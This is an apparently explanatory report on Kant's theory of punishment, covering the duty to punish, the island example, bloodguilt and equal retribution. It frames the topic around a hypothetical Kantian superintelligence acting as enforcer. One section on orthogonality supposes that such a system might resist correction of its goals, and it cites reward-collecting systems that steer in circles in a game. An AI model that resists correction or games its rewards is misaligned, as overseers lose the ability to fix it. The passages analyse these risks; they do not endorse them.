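# Kant's theory of punishment and a superintelligence as its enforcer

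## Kant's theory of law and the idea of a Kantian superintelligence

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who held that the state must punish criminals because they deserve it, that the punishment must equal the crime, and that murderers must be executed. He argued for these claims in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), a book on law and politics that forms the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. A Kantian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial agent that is far more capable than humans in nearly every domain and acts on Kant's moral principles because it accepts them. Such an agent could perhaps detect crimes that no police force would find, and people might be unable to resist its sentences, so it matters how Kant's principles would have it treat wrongdoers. Writers on AI safety have paid very little attention to this specific question. Answering it requires both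 scholarship on Kant's legal philosophy and the debate over what a superintelligence would want, which are seldom discussed together.

### The categorical imperative

Kant's moral philosophy starts from a principle he called the categorical imperative, which binds people whatever they want. Ordinary advice depends on what someone wants, as advice to exercise in order to get fit applies only to people who want to be fit. Kant gave his main argument for the categorical imperative in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he stated it in several formulas.

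The universal law formula (4:421; numbers like this give the volume and page in the Prussian Academy's edition of Kant) is a test for maxims. A maxim is the rule on which a person acts, including her purpose. Kant tells her to act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will as a universal law. His example is a man who needs money and borrows it on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises or be able to borrow on them, so the man's maxim works for him only as long as other people don't follow it.

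The humanity formula (4:429) requires everyone to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because people constantly use each other as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* reports that Kant addressed this worry in his lectures with the example of a tradesman who repairs a house. He serves the owner's purpose, but he has agreed to the exchange for a purpose of his own, the money. The lender in the previous example made no such agreement. The formula also makes punishment a delicate matter for Kant. A state that jails a man only to frighten others is using him merely as a means (6:331), and Kant goes on to call the law of punishment a categorical imperative.

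### Right, virtue and the use of force

Kant divided morality into right, which concerns outer conduct and which others may enforce, and virtue, which concerns inner motives and which nobody can enforce. In *The Science of Right* (W. Hastie's English version of the *Doctrine of Right*), he even allows that I may wish in my heart to infringe your freedom, provided that I never do so by an external action. A shopkeeper who pays his suppliers only because he fears the bailiff has therefore done everything that right requires. Virtue also requires him to pay because he owes the money, and force cannot give him that motive.

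According to Kant's universal principle of right (6:230), outer conduct is rightful when it leaves room for everyone else's freedom under a law that binds all alike. Freedom here means independence from another person's choice, not having many options or getting what one wants. In *Authority and Coercion* (2004), the philosopher of law Arthur Ripstein observes that a slave with a kind master and plenty of latitude is just as unfree, because every choice he makes remains at the master's discretion.

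Kant argues (6:231) that force can be justified even if right protects only freedom, which force takes away. An action is wrong when it hinders freedom that could coexist with everyone else's. Resisting a hindrance to an effect helps to bring that effect about. Coercion against a wrongful action hinders a hindrance to freedom, so it is consistent with freedom and is itself right. If one man has locked another in a cellar, neighbours who break down the door and hold the captor off restrict only a use of freedom that he never had a right to. Kant concludes that a right and the authority to compel are the same thing. In his example, a creditor's right to repayment is the authority to make the debtor pay.

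Ripstein thinks that many readers have mistaken this argument for a justification of punishment. They picture coercion as a threat of sanctions, but the creditor in Kant's example has a right to compel payment and no right to punish non-payment. On Ripstein's reading, the argument plainly covers stopping an assault or recovering stolen goods. It less plainly covers executing a murderer, since the victim is already dead and nobody can now hinder the deed. Kant needs a further step to get from force that prevents or undoes a wrong to force that responds to a wrong already done. His interpreters disagree about what that step is and whether it rests on desert or on the deterrent effect of the threat.

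Kant also considers who may use force. He imagines a state of nature, a condition without public courts in which everyone relies on their own judgment about what is right. Even honest neighbours can disagree about a boundary, and if each enforces his own opinion, each is subject to the other's choice, which the innate right to freedom rules out. Kant infers that people have a duty to leave this condition and enter a rightful one, with public laws, common courts and common enforcement (6:312), and that others may force the reluctant to join. The argument does not appeal to anyone's welfare. Kant denies that a ruler may impose a conception of happiness on citizens, because that would treat them like children (8:290–91). It seems to follow that an agent would not gain a right to rule people by knowing far better than they do what is good for them.

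Scholars disagree about how closely Kant's theory of law depends on the categorical imperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek hold that the *Doctrine of Right* is independent of Kant's ethics, while Paul Guyer and Michael Nance defend its place within them. If Wood and Willaschek are correct, a machine could accept the categorical imperative without being committed to anything Kant wrote about courts, judges or executioners, unless it also accepted his theory of law.

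### Punishment and retributivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as a burden that someone claiming the authority to punish imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending both to burden and to condemn. Taxes fall outside this definition because burdening people is not their purpose, and a parking ticket may fall outside it because it can deter without condemning anyone.

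Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified because the wrongdoer deserves it. It has a negative and a positive form, and Kant's critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they confuse the two.

Negative retributivism is the claim that a state may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve. Suppose a judge could end a wave of shoplifting by sending one teenage thief to prison for twenty years. Negative retributivism forbids this sentence even if it would work, but it does not require the judge to punish the thief at all. She may let him go if punishing him would do no one any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) calls the usual wording confusing, because a limit set by desert implies that punishment up to the limit is deserved, which gives the state some reason to inflict it. The entry instead describes wrongdoers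 as forfeiting their right against proportionate punishment. The usual wording is adequate here as long as "deserve" is read only as setting an upper limit.

Positive retributivism is the claim that the guilty ought to be punished because they deserve it. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests it with a case. A rapist has fallen ill since his conviction and can never rape again. He also has enough money that he has no motive for other crimes. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island, on condition that he regularly appears in prison clothes in videos that persuade the public he is serving hard time. Nobody will discover the trick. The public is safe from him and the videos deter others, yet many people feel there is still a reason to punish him more harshly, and that reason would have to come from what he deserves.

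A reason to punish can be outweighed, though. Someone might think that the rapist deserves prison but that the cost of the prison, or the suffering of his children, is a stronger reason not to imprison him. Positive retributivism with a strict duty to punish allows no such exceptions, whatever the consequences, and this is the version that makes a Kantian superintelligence alarming.

Some theories of punishment combine deterrence and desert. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows here, separated the question of why a society should have punishment at all from the questions of whom it should punish and how much. A mixed theory can answer "to deter crime" to the first and "the guilty, as they deserve" to the other two. A thoroughgoing retributivist answers all three by appeal to desert.

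### Would a superintelligence come to agree with Kant?

A superintelligence might arrive at Kant's principles by reasoning, or its designers might build them in. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) attributes to Kant the view that more rational agents better understand what is moral and are more motivated to do it. If that were so, an agent much more rational than any human would also be much more moral, and its designers would not have to do anything special to make it so.

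*What might superintelligences value?*, a short essay published by Oxford University Press in 2015, presents the issue as a disagreement between Kant and David Hume. For Humeans, knowledge helps an agent satisfy its desires but gives it no reason to change them. For Kantians, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings converge as they learn more. The essay concedes that a machine might be very good at manipulating its surroundings without being rational in the sense that would make its values converge with those of others. But it argues that the kind of machine people would want, one that is reliably good to humans, would need to understand from the inside what it is to have goals that others can thwart, and that a machine with that understanding is a rational agent. So if Kant is right, the values of friendly machines would converge. According to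 the essay, this is not reassuring, because humans might be irrelevant to those values.

A commenter objected that the categorical imperative is a formal principle and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. That seems fair for Kant's theory of right, where he sets people's ends aside, though in his theory of virtue he says that some ends are duties. It would be closer to Kant to claim that rational agents converge on the same principle, whatever else they want.

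The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could have any amount of that skill even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view of motivation. Even if there are objective moral facts, and fully understanding them would move any agent to act on them, a machine might plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

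Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense but deny that it supports the usual warnings about superintelligence. They argue that those warnings rely on a broader intelligence, one that can step outside a task and look at the wider situation. Their example is a vastly improved Go program. If it could think "I cannot win if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances", as the warnings require, they ask why it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Humans have such thoughts and sometimes revise their goals because of them.

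Leonard Dung, a philosopher who works on AI risk, gives the most direct answer in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, might write excellent ethics papers, and would be able to reconsider its goals. But it may lack a motive to change them, since a change would nearly always make things worse by the standard of its present goal. In a plain summary of the article, Dung compares it to a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason not to let it change.

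A second objection that Dung considers comes from metaethics. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them. And if judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, a view called moral internalism, then the superintelligence would be moved to act morally. Both premises have support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism, against 45% for the opposite view. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine will still have killed everyone.

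That reply looks sound. Dung's explanation of why humans revise their final goals and machines might not is weaker. He suggests that the true final goals of humans are drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But hunger strikers put a principle above their drive for food, and it is hard to see why that principle should not count as a final goal. His other, more modest suggestion draws on reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems in which programmers choose a reward and the system learns to collect it. Systems have become very good at collecting rewards that make no sense, for instance by steering in endless circles in a video game. Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. So the convergence claim has not been refuted, but nobody can rely on it.

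### Building Kant in

According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly any final goal can be combined with great intelligence. It therefore seems that a superintelligence could be devoted to the categorical imperative or to a strict duty to punish, although the thesis counts against the idea that such a system would arise by itself. Bostrom and Dung write about paperclips and sand grains, but the thesis extends easily to moral goals, particularly as Dung counts anything that motivates a system's behaviour as a goal. If an agent has reason to protect its goals from change, a superintelligence built on a mistaken reading of Kant might resist correction.

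The University of Kansas news release *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025) describes a paper in which Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that designers could use a Kantian framework to align AI systems with human values. She thinks that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, are sensitive enough to context to serve some of the functions that practical judgment serves in people, but she denies that they are moral agents. She compares them to children, who copy honest behaviour before they can understand why honesty matters.

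Many Kantians would have a stronger doubt. Kant held that human choice is free in a deep sense tied to rationality, and that moral agents give the law to themselves. A machine trained to produce Kantian verdicts may do neither. This matters a great deal to whether the machine has virtue or could hold the authority of a judge, but less to predicting what would happen to the people it sentenced, since right concerns outer conduct and an imitation of a Kantian judge could impose the same penalties as a real one.

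The rest of this report therefore examines how a superintelligence would punish if it sincerely accepted Kant's principles and could act on them.

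## The duty to punish and the last murderer on the island

How a superintelligent enforcer of Kant's theory would treat the guilty depends on whether Kant thought that a state must punish them or only that it may. In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:331–333), he defends both a ban on punishing anyone merely as a means to some good and a duty to punish the guilty. A judge could accept the ban and reject the duty, though Kant moves between them so quickly that they can look like a single claim.

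### The law of punishment as a categorical imperative

Kant defines the right to punish as a ruler's right to inflict pain on a subject because he has committed a crime. A court may not punish him merely to promote some other good, for society or for the criminal himself, because people are not things that others may use for their own purposes. The court must find him punishable before anyone considers what benefit his punishment might bring. Kant would therefore object if a court chose whom to hang in order to frighten other murderers, but not if hanging a murderer happened to have that effect.

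Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, imagines a state whose people believe that a woman called Cecile has committed a horrendous crime. The government knows that she is innocent but does not know who did it. Punishing her anyway would calm the public and deter would-be criminals, but it would use her as a tool for both purposes. The humanity formula condemns this directly, and few people disagree. Tunick (1996) points out in *Is Kant a Retributivist?* that even utilitarians who choose rules by their results accept a rule against punishing the innocent, since a practice without that rule would do little good.

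Even if a state punishes only the guilty, its threats might still seem to use people as mere means. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel complained that a state that relies on threats is like a man raising a stick to a dog. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* (2025) replies on Kant's behalf that people, unlike a dog that can respond only to the stick, can also obey out of respect for the law, even when they think a crime would benefit them. If that is right, a Kantian state may threaten and punish its citizens without treating them as mere means.

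Kant writes that the law of punishment is a categorical imperative, and he warns against looking for an advantage that would release a criminal from punishment or even reduce it. He adds that if justice goes, there is no longer any value in human beings' living on earth (6:332). Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant's Legal Philosophy*, takes this to mean that no deviation from the law of punishment is permissible, but he also discusses four kinds of killing for which Kant himself withholds the death penalty.

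Calling a law a categorical imperative means that it binds people whatever they want, but does not tell us what it commands. "Never torture anyone" could be just as categorical as "punish every murderer". In this sentence, Kant condemns one kind of reason for leniency, the advantage it would bring. Suppose that a judge frees a murderer because the police tortured him until he led them to the body. She may be making a mistake, but she is not trading his punishment for a benefit, so it is not clear that Kant's warning applies to her.

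Kant also illustrates the warning oddly. He blames those who want to let criminals off for following the "Pharisaical saying" that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish. In John's Gospel, the high priest Caiaphas uses this saying to argue for killing Jesus. It is an argument for sacrificing an innocent man, so it illustrates the ban well, but Kant uses it against sparing the guilty and does not explain the connection.

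Kant's own example fits better (6:332). A medical college proposes to spare a criminal sentenced to death if he agrees to dangerous experiments and survives them, so that physicians can learn something useful. Kant says the court would reject the proposal with contempt, because "justice ceases to be justice if it can be bought for any price whatsoever."

Kant objects that the court would be selling justice, which it has no right to sell. The humanity formula does not explain this objection well, even though the physicians want to use the man's body, because he agrees to the bargain and it may be his only chance of staying alive. If the tradesman in Kant's lectures is not merely a means because he repairs the house for money, the condemned man has an even better reason to take part. Someone might reply that nobody facing execution can agree freely, but Kant does not make that reply and includes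 the man's agreement in the example.

Tunick thinks the case commits Kant to more than sparing the innocent. When a state punishes a criminal, it must give him what he deserves, no less and no more. But Tunick thinks the case neither supports nor contradicts a duty to punish everyone who is guilty. This seems slightly too cautious, because Kant has just warned against releasing criminals altogether for the sake of an advantage. Tunick is right, though, that the man has already been sentenced. The example shows that a court may not cancel a deserved sentence because cancelling it would be useful, but it doesn't explain why the court had to pass one.

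### Arguments for a duty to punish

Respect for persons explains the ban on using people more easily than it explains the duty to punish. The state uses Cecile when it frames her, but it is hard to say whom it uses when it lets a guilty man go free. The man welcomes his release. His victim may have a serious grievance, but ignoring a grievance is different from using someone as a tool. Kant's defenders therefore need a further argument for the duty to punish, and they have offered several.

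One argument for the duty to punish is that the state owes punishment to the criminal himself. Campbell (2024), in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse*, reconstructs this argument from Kant's account of imputation, the judgment that a person is the free author of a deed and answerable for it (6:227). When a court imputes a murder to a man, it gains the authority to enforce the rightful consequences. The law that fixes those consequences comes from the citizens' general will, which includes the criminal's own will so far as he is rational (6:335). He therefore cannot complain of the sentence, because his own reason endorses the law. If the court excuses him, it suggests that he was not the author of the deed.

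This argument has some force, since many adults would rather hear that they did wrong than that they couldn't help it. But even if a murderer has no complaint when the state punishes him, it doesn't follow that he has one when it doesn't. A creditor can cancel a debt without denying that the debtor borrowed the money, and a court could likewise convict a murderer in public, declare him fully responsible, and impose no punishment. A Kantian who says this would insult him has to show that only suffering can express the judgment that he is responsible, and it is hard to find an argument for that in these pages.

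Campbell finds a different difficulty in Kant's view that a shipwrecked woman who pushes someone off a plank to save her own life is culpable but should not be punished. If executing a killer is the only way to treat her as an end in herself, then sparing the woman wrongs her. Campbell looks for a solution in Kant's wider moral philosophy because he does not think Kant's remarks on punishment contain one.

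Another argument, which Duindam finds in the medical case, appeals to equality before the law. The state must punish equally serious crimes equally, and it cannot do so if one criminal can escape punishment by being useful. Duindam compares a student who spends weeks on a perfect essay with a classmate who writes a terrible one in the hour before class. If both get the same grade, the hard-working student has a complaint, even though she got the grade she deserved. Tunick considers a similar argument about two murderers, Smith and Jones. If the state has executed Jones, sparing Smith might be unfair to Jones, and also to people who were tempted to murder but held back.

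These comparisons apply only once the state has punished somebody. A state that spares every murderer treats them all alike, just as a teacher who gives no grades treats all her students alike. So equality cannot explain why a state must punish at all, although it may give a state that has executed ninety-nine murderers a reason to execute the hundredth. Tunick reasonably asks whether that reason is strong enough to justify killing a man.

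A theory of fair burdens better explains the duty to punish. Tunick quotes a version from the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who wrote in 1970 that Kant based his theory of punishment on the view that political obligation is a matter of reciprocity. The law gives everyone security and in return requires everyone to restrain themselves. A tax evader enjoys the security and keeps his money, which gives him an unfair advantage over people who paid, and punishment takes that advantage away. On this account, a state that punished nobody would still be unjust, because it would let people who broke the law profit from the restraint of everyone who obeyed it.

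The theory suits tax evasion much better than murder. Most people don't find it a burden to refrain from killing their neighbours, so it is unclear what advantage a murderer has over them that an execution could remove. The theory also relies more on Kant's general view of political obligation than on anything he writes about the medical college or the island. Tunick reports that by 1987 Murphy himself was wondering whether Kant had a theory of punishment at all.

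Perhaps a retributivist should say that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that no further argument is necessary. Kant sometimes writes as if he thought so. Thomason's *The Symbol of Justice* collects several examples, including a passage from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) about a man who likes to annoy peaceful people and finally gets a thrashing. Kant thinks that everyone would approve of the thrashing, even if no good came of it, and that the man himself would have to recognise its justice.

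Many readers will share the feeling, but it may be good that the man was thrashed even if nobody had a duty to thrash him. Also, according to *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?*, the Kantian state punishes people for knowingly breaking the law and leaves their moral depravity to God. If measuring wickedness is not the state's role, then wicked people's deserving to suffer does not by itself give the state a duty to make them suffer.

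### The island case

Kant comes closest to isolating that duty in his most famous example (6:333). The inhabitants of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter throughout the world. Kant writes that they would first have to execute the last murderer remaining in their prison.

The island example removes the usual purposes of punishment. Executing the murderer cannot reform him, and it cannot deter his fellow citizens because their society is about to dissolve. Public safety could still be a reason to execute him, since the islanders might otherwise have to free him and he might kill someone elsewhere. But if they could leave him alone on the island with food and water, he would endanger nobody, and nothing Kant writes suggests that he would then consider the execution less necessary.

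Some interpreters have still tried to find a deterrent purpose in the execution. B. Sharon Byrd, whom Tunick discusses, emphasises that the islanders are moving to other societies, not returning to a state of nature, and thinks the execution can still deter. Tunick replies that Kant's argument should not depend on where people go next, because Kant mentions the dispersal only as an example of how a society might dissolve. Don Scheid suggests that sparing the man would amount to announcing that people may commit murder when their society is about to end. Tunick thinks this conflicts with Scheid's own view that desert, not deterrence, should decide whom the state punishes.

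The execution also comes too late to deter anyone on the island. A month earlier, it was useful for the islanders to believe that the state would execute murderers right up to the end, because someone might otherwise have killed, expecting to escape punishment when everyone left. But hanging the man on the final morning cannot affect what they believed then. It could affect people in other countries if they heard about it, so suppose they never will. Kant would presumably still want the execution.

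Kant gives two reasons for executing the last murderer. The execution ensures that "each has done to him what his deeds deserve", and it keeps bloodguilt from clinging to the people, who would otherwise count as collaborators in a public violation of justice. Tunick concludes that Kant is committed here to positive retributivism, the view that the state must punish the guilty, and not merely punish them correctly if it punishes them at all. The medical case did not establish that commitment.

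Mertens calls the appeal to bloodguilt "a rather odd forward looking argument", and it does sound like one, because the islanders are to kill the murderer now to avoid guilt later. But guilt would be a peculiar consequence to appeal to. On any ordinary understanding of guilt, the islanders become guilty by sparing him only if sparing him is wrong. Their guilt therefore cannot be what makes it wrong, just as the fact that liars are guilty of lying doesn't explain why lying is wrong. Either desert alone must justify the execution, or bloodguilt is something other than ordinary guilt.

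Executing the last murderer does the islanders almost no harm, since it only delays their ships by a day. The example can therefore show that the duty to punish does not depend on any benefit, but it cannot show that the duty would hold if punishing did great harm. A strict duty would have to hold even then, yet Kant allows a little later (6:334) that a sovereign may spare murderers when there are so many that executing them all would endanger the state.

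### Three readings of bloodguilt

The German word is *Blutschuld*, and its biblical flavour embarrasses many of Kant's admirers. Some treat it as hyperbole, a more emphatic way of repeating that murderers deserve to die. Thomason objects that Kant had already made this point in ordinary terms when he argued that whoever kills another kills himself. If he only wanted to make it more forcefully, such a mysterious word is a strange choice. This isn't decisive, since people do get carried away when they write about murder. But Kant uses the same word in three other places, which makes that explanation less likely.

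Others read the passage as a claim about complicity, which the word "collaborators" supports. On this reading, if the islanders sail away and leave a murderer unpunished, they all take part in an injustice. Thomason reports Allen Wood's version, in which the public must apply its established rules consistently and shares in the injustice if it does not. Wood's version has the same gap as the argument from equality, since it assumes that the rules already require murderers to be executed.

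Thomason has two further objections. First, Kant holds that people do wrong in the highest degree when they choose to remain outside a rightful condition, and dissolving the state seems about as serious a wrong, since it leaves everyone without courts. Second, it would be very strange to abolish the entire legal order and then worry about failing to carry out one execution.

A defender of Kant can answer part of this objection. Even if the islanders are wrong to leave, they can hang the murderer first, and being about to do one wrong does not free them to do another. In Kant's example they may also be moving to countries with their own courts, in which case nobody returns to the state of nature. But the objection does count against anyone who sees the execution as a service to the rightful condition on the island, because people who are about to abolish a legal order are in a poor position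 to kill a man for its sake.

Thomason takes the other objection from Eoin O'Connell. Punishing criminals is the state's task, yet Kant says the guilt for failing to do so clings to the people. Why should ordinary islanders bear that guilt, rather than the officials who left the murderer alive in his cell?

Kant's wording suggests an answer, since the people incur bloodguilt for "not having insisted upon" the punishment. They should have demanded that their officials hang the man, though they did not have to do it themselves. Kant also bases lawmaking authority on the united will of the people (6:313), so the officials were acting in their name, and once the state has gone there is no one else left to blame. This seems a reasonable defence of the complicity reading, but it makes bloodguilt secondary. The fishermen share in a failure only if the officials had a duty to execute the man, and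 complicity cannot explain where that duty came from.

Thomason proposes that bloodguilt is a symbol. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant explains that some ideas cannot appear in experience, so people have to represent them indirectly. Thinking about how a single will drives both a handmill and a despotic state may help someone understand despotism better, although the two do not look alike. He believes that people can think about God only in this way, and that doing so is harmless as long as they use the symbol to guide their conduct and do not mistake it for knowledge.

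She supports this with the three other passages in which Kant mentions bloodguilt. At the end of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes how people imagine justice as a power above even Jupiter that decides with iron necessity. On this view, innocent blood cries out for vengeance, and if the criminal escapes, either his descendants must suffer or he must suffer in a life after death. A wise ruler refuses to pardon a murdering duellist because the pardon would bring bloodguilt upon his land. In a draft for the same work, Kant remarks that theologians have found unpunished crime so intolerable that they would rather have an innocent person take on the punishment or children atone for their parents. In another draft, he writes that bloodguilt lies upon a country and that innocent successors must remove it.

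Thomason reads these remarks as descriptions of how people think about justice. If they were recommendations, Kant would be telling states to punish a dead murderer's grandchildren, which his ban on using people plainly forbids. We are convinced that wickedness should meet with harm, and the connection feels so tight that it seems to be part of the concept of punishment. But we cannot prove that the wicked will suffer, and often they don't. The image of a stain that stays on the land until somebody removes it captures how inescapable the demand for punishment feels. On this reading, the islanders are right that they would gain nothing by killing the man, but they are wrong to suppose that an execution must serve some further purpose.

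This is the best available explanation of why Kant chose such a strange word. It is less helpful on whether the islanders ought to execute anyone, because a demand can feel inescapable without being justified, as in an inherited blood feud. Kant concedes, in the passage about Jupiter, that this idea of punitive justice involves principles we cannot reconcile with those we would use in experience. O'Connell takes the island passage to express a categorical imperative to punish wrongdoing. Thomason argues only that bloodguilt represents how demanding justice is, and she declines to claim that we have a duty to punish.

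She also acknowledges that only the island passage is about legal punishment. The others concern justice more broadly, including the kind people expect from God. She connects them by arguing that everyone who designs a penal system already has beliefs about desert, and that Kant wants the law not to contradict those beliefs. That seems plausible, and it would explain why Kant worries about sovereigns who pardon murderers. But respecting a widespread conviction is a fairly modest reason, and it seems far from enough to require people who are about to leave forever to kill a prisoner first.

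### Three forms of the duty

If Kant is right that there is a duty to punish, it could be a duty of an office, a duty about one's own conduct or an agent-neutral duty. Kant does not use these categories, so readers have to infer his view from what he says about rulers, courts and the islanders. The differences would matter a great deal if the duty belonged to someone very powerful.

A duty of office belongs to whoever holds a post and covers the people under that post's authority. A tax inspector has to collect taxes in her district, but her neighbours don't, and neither does she after she retires. A duty about one's own conduct belongs to everyone and concerns what each person does. I should keep my promises, even if breaking one would cause two strangers to keep theirs. An agent-neutral duty gives everyone the same goal, in this case fewer unpunished crimes, wherever the crimes occur and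 whoever punishes them.

Suppose a governor holds one murderer, and a neighbouring state is about to release two. The state offers to execute both if the governor frees his. If the duty to punish is agent-neutral, he should accept, since one unpunished murderer is better than two. If it is a duty of his office, he should refuse, because he is responsible only for the man in his cells. If it is a duty about his own conduct, he should also refuse, because he would be the one letting a murderer go. Kant's reply to the medical college suggests that Kant would refuse too, since he says there that justice is not for sale at any price, and the two executions would be the price of the prisoner's release.

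Most of what Kant writes at 6:331–333 fits a duty that belongs to an office. The right to punish is a ruler's right against a subject, and Kant insists that a court, not private judgment, must apply the law of retribution (6:332). Duindam points out that in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tells ordinary people that they have a duty to be forgiving and should not even call on God for vengeance. Duindam also imagines a man, Bertold, who learns that his neighbour Alfred has robbed a shop and locks him in his own basement. Bertold's basement might be nicer than the local prison, and Alfred may deserve to be locked up, but Bertold's behaviour is outrageous. It would be hard to explain what is wrong with it if everyone had a duty to reduce the number of unpunished crimes.

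The remark about collaborators introduces a duty about the islanders' own conduct. They must not be party to an injustice that their officials commit in their name, but this duty covers only their own prisoner. As they scatter throughout the world, they will surely pass through places where murderers go unpunished, and Kant doesn't suggest that they will bear any bloodguilt if they fail to hunt those murderers down.

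Kant is describing divine justice, which he places above even Jupiter, when he writes of crime that cannot remain unavenged and blood that cries out from the land. This language is the best evidence for an agent-neutral duty, because taken by itself it sounds as though someone must make sure that every crime anywhere is punished. But if anyone has that duty, it isn't a human government, let alone a private person who thinks the government has been lax.

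So the text supports a duty to punish that belongs to an office, and a duty on citizens to insist that their officials carry it out. An agent that did not hold the office would not have the official duty, however good it was at catching murderers. Kant also leaves unsettled how hard a ruler who does hold the office must look for murderers he hasn't caught, since the last murderer on the island is already in prison and the man who interests the medical college has already been sentenced.

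## Equal retribution and the death penalty

Kant uses the ius talionis, the law of retribution, to determine how officials should carry out their duty to punish. It requires that the punishment equal the crime. He compares it to the pointer on a pair of scales and illustrates it with examples: if you insult another citizen, you insult yourself; if you steal from him, you steal from yourself; and if you kill him, you kill yourself (6:332).

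Kant thinks that only the law of retribution can settle both the kind and the amount of a punishment, because every other standard fluctuates and lets in irrelevant considerations. A judge who sentences pickpockets according to what will deter others might give them five years in a summer when pickpocketing is common, and five weeks once the city has installed better street lights, although the thieves did the same thing. Stuckenberg (2019), in *Kants Inselbeispiel*, adds that the need to deter or reform people has no built-in limit, so a theory that relies on it cannot explain why punishments should be proportionate.

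This is a good objection to letting deterrence set the sentence, but a much weaker argument for the ius talionis. Yost (2010), in *Kant’s Justification of the Death Penalty Reconsidered*, defends Kant's case for executing murderers, although he himself thinks the death penalty is unjust. Even he concedes that the ius talionis is not the only alternative to deterrence. A legislature could rank crimes by seriousness and penalties by severity, then match the two lists without requiring any penalty to resemble its crime. Stuckenberg also points out that a principle of equality does not specify what should be weighed against what. He quotes notes from Kant's lectures of 1793–94 in which Kant teaches that once a punishment is just, prudence and mercy may settle its degree and kind, which is hard to reconcile with the *Doctrine of Right*.

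### How Kant matches punishments to crimes

Kant starts with insults (6:332). A rich man might happily pay a fine for the pleasure of insulting someone, so a fine bears no relation to what he did. Kant would have a court make him apologise in public and kiss the hand of the person he insulted, even if that person is of a lower class. If a man of high rank hits an innocent commoner, he should apologise and spend time in harsh solitary confinement, which will hurt his vanity as well as make him uncomfortable.

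The rich man is punished for his insult with about as much humiliation as he caused, rather than with an insult in return. The court has to consider his wealth and rank to get the amount right. Yost calls this proportional retribution, in which the punishment does as much harm as the crime. Yost thinks Kant also uses strict retribution, in which the punishment repeats the deed.

Kant needs a longer argument to derive the punishment for theft (6:333). A thief makes everyone's property insecure, so by the law of retribution he deprives himself of security in any possible property. He now has nothing and can acquire nothing, but he still wants to live, which requires other people to feed him. Since the state won't do this for free, he must do whatever work it gives him, and he becomes a slave for a time or permanently.

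The first step looks exaggerated, since stealing a coat does not abolish property. Kant seems to be imagining what would happen if everyone stole, as he does with the man who borrows money on a false promise. Waldron reads the whole doctrine this way in *Lex Talionis*. On his reading, the court does to the offender what he did to others to show him what it would be like if everyone behaved as he did. But Waldron points out that nobody has a general duty to make people feel the results of universalising their actions, and Kant needs to explain why a crime should create one. Kant's argument also leaves the length of the sentence open. A coat thief and a banker who empties a pension fund both make property insecure, and "for a time or permanently" does not specify how many years either should serve.

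In an appendix he added in 1798 (6:363), Kant discusses crimes that a state cannot return in kind, because doing so would be impossible or itself a crime against humanity. He proposes castration for rape and pederasty, and permanent expulsion from civil society for bestiality. He writes that a criminal has no grounds for complaint if he suffers what he did to others according to the spirit of the penal law, even if not the letter. It is hard to see how castration satisfies the spirit of equality, since the rapist did not castrate anyone. Castration matches rape only as cutting off a hand would match theft, and Kant does not recommend that punishment for thieves.

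### Equal in what respect?

Waldron observes that a punishment can never be the same event as the crime. It can only be an act of the same type, and every act belongs to many types. One murder might be a killing, a shooting, a shooting with an antique pistol and an act done on a Tuesday. Nobody thinks the state must therefore execute the murderer on a Tuesday. The punishment also can't share the wrongness of the crime, because a punishment is supposed to be right. Waldron concludes that it should share some or all of the features that made the crime wrong. If the shooting was wrong because it killed a human being, the ius talionis may give a reason to kill the murderer but gives no reason to shoot him.

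This account covers crimes for which "an eye for an eye" seems unworkable. Fraud is wrong partly because it leaves people unable to plan, so a court could sentence a fraudster to community service on days that a probation officer picks at the last minute. Perjury obstructs the courts, so a perjurer might lose access to them for a while. Stuckenberg worries that like-for-like punishment cannot take account of the offender's state of mind, which Kant says affects imputation. Waldron replies that a careless driver and an assassin act on different maxims, so their acts are wrong in different ways and they should suffer different punishments.

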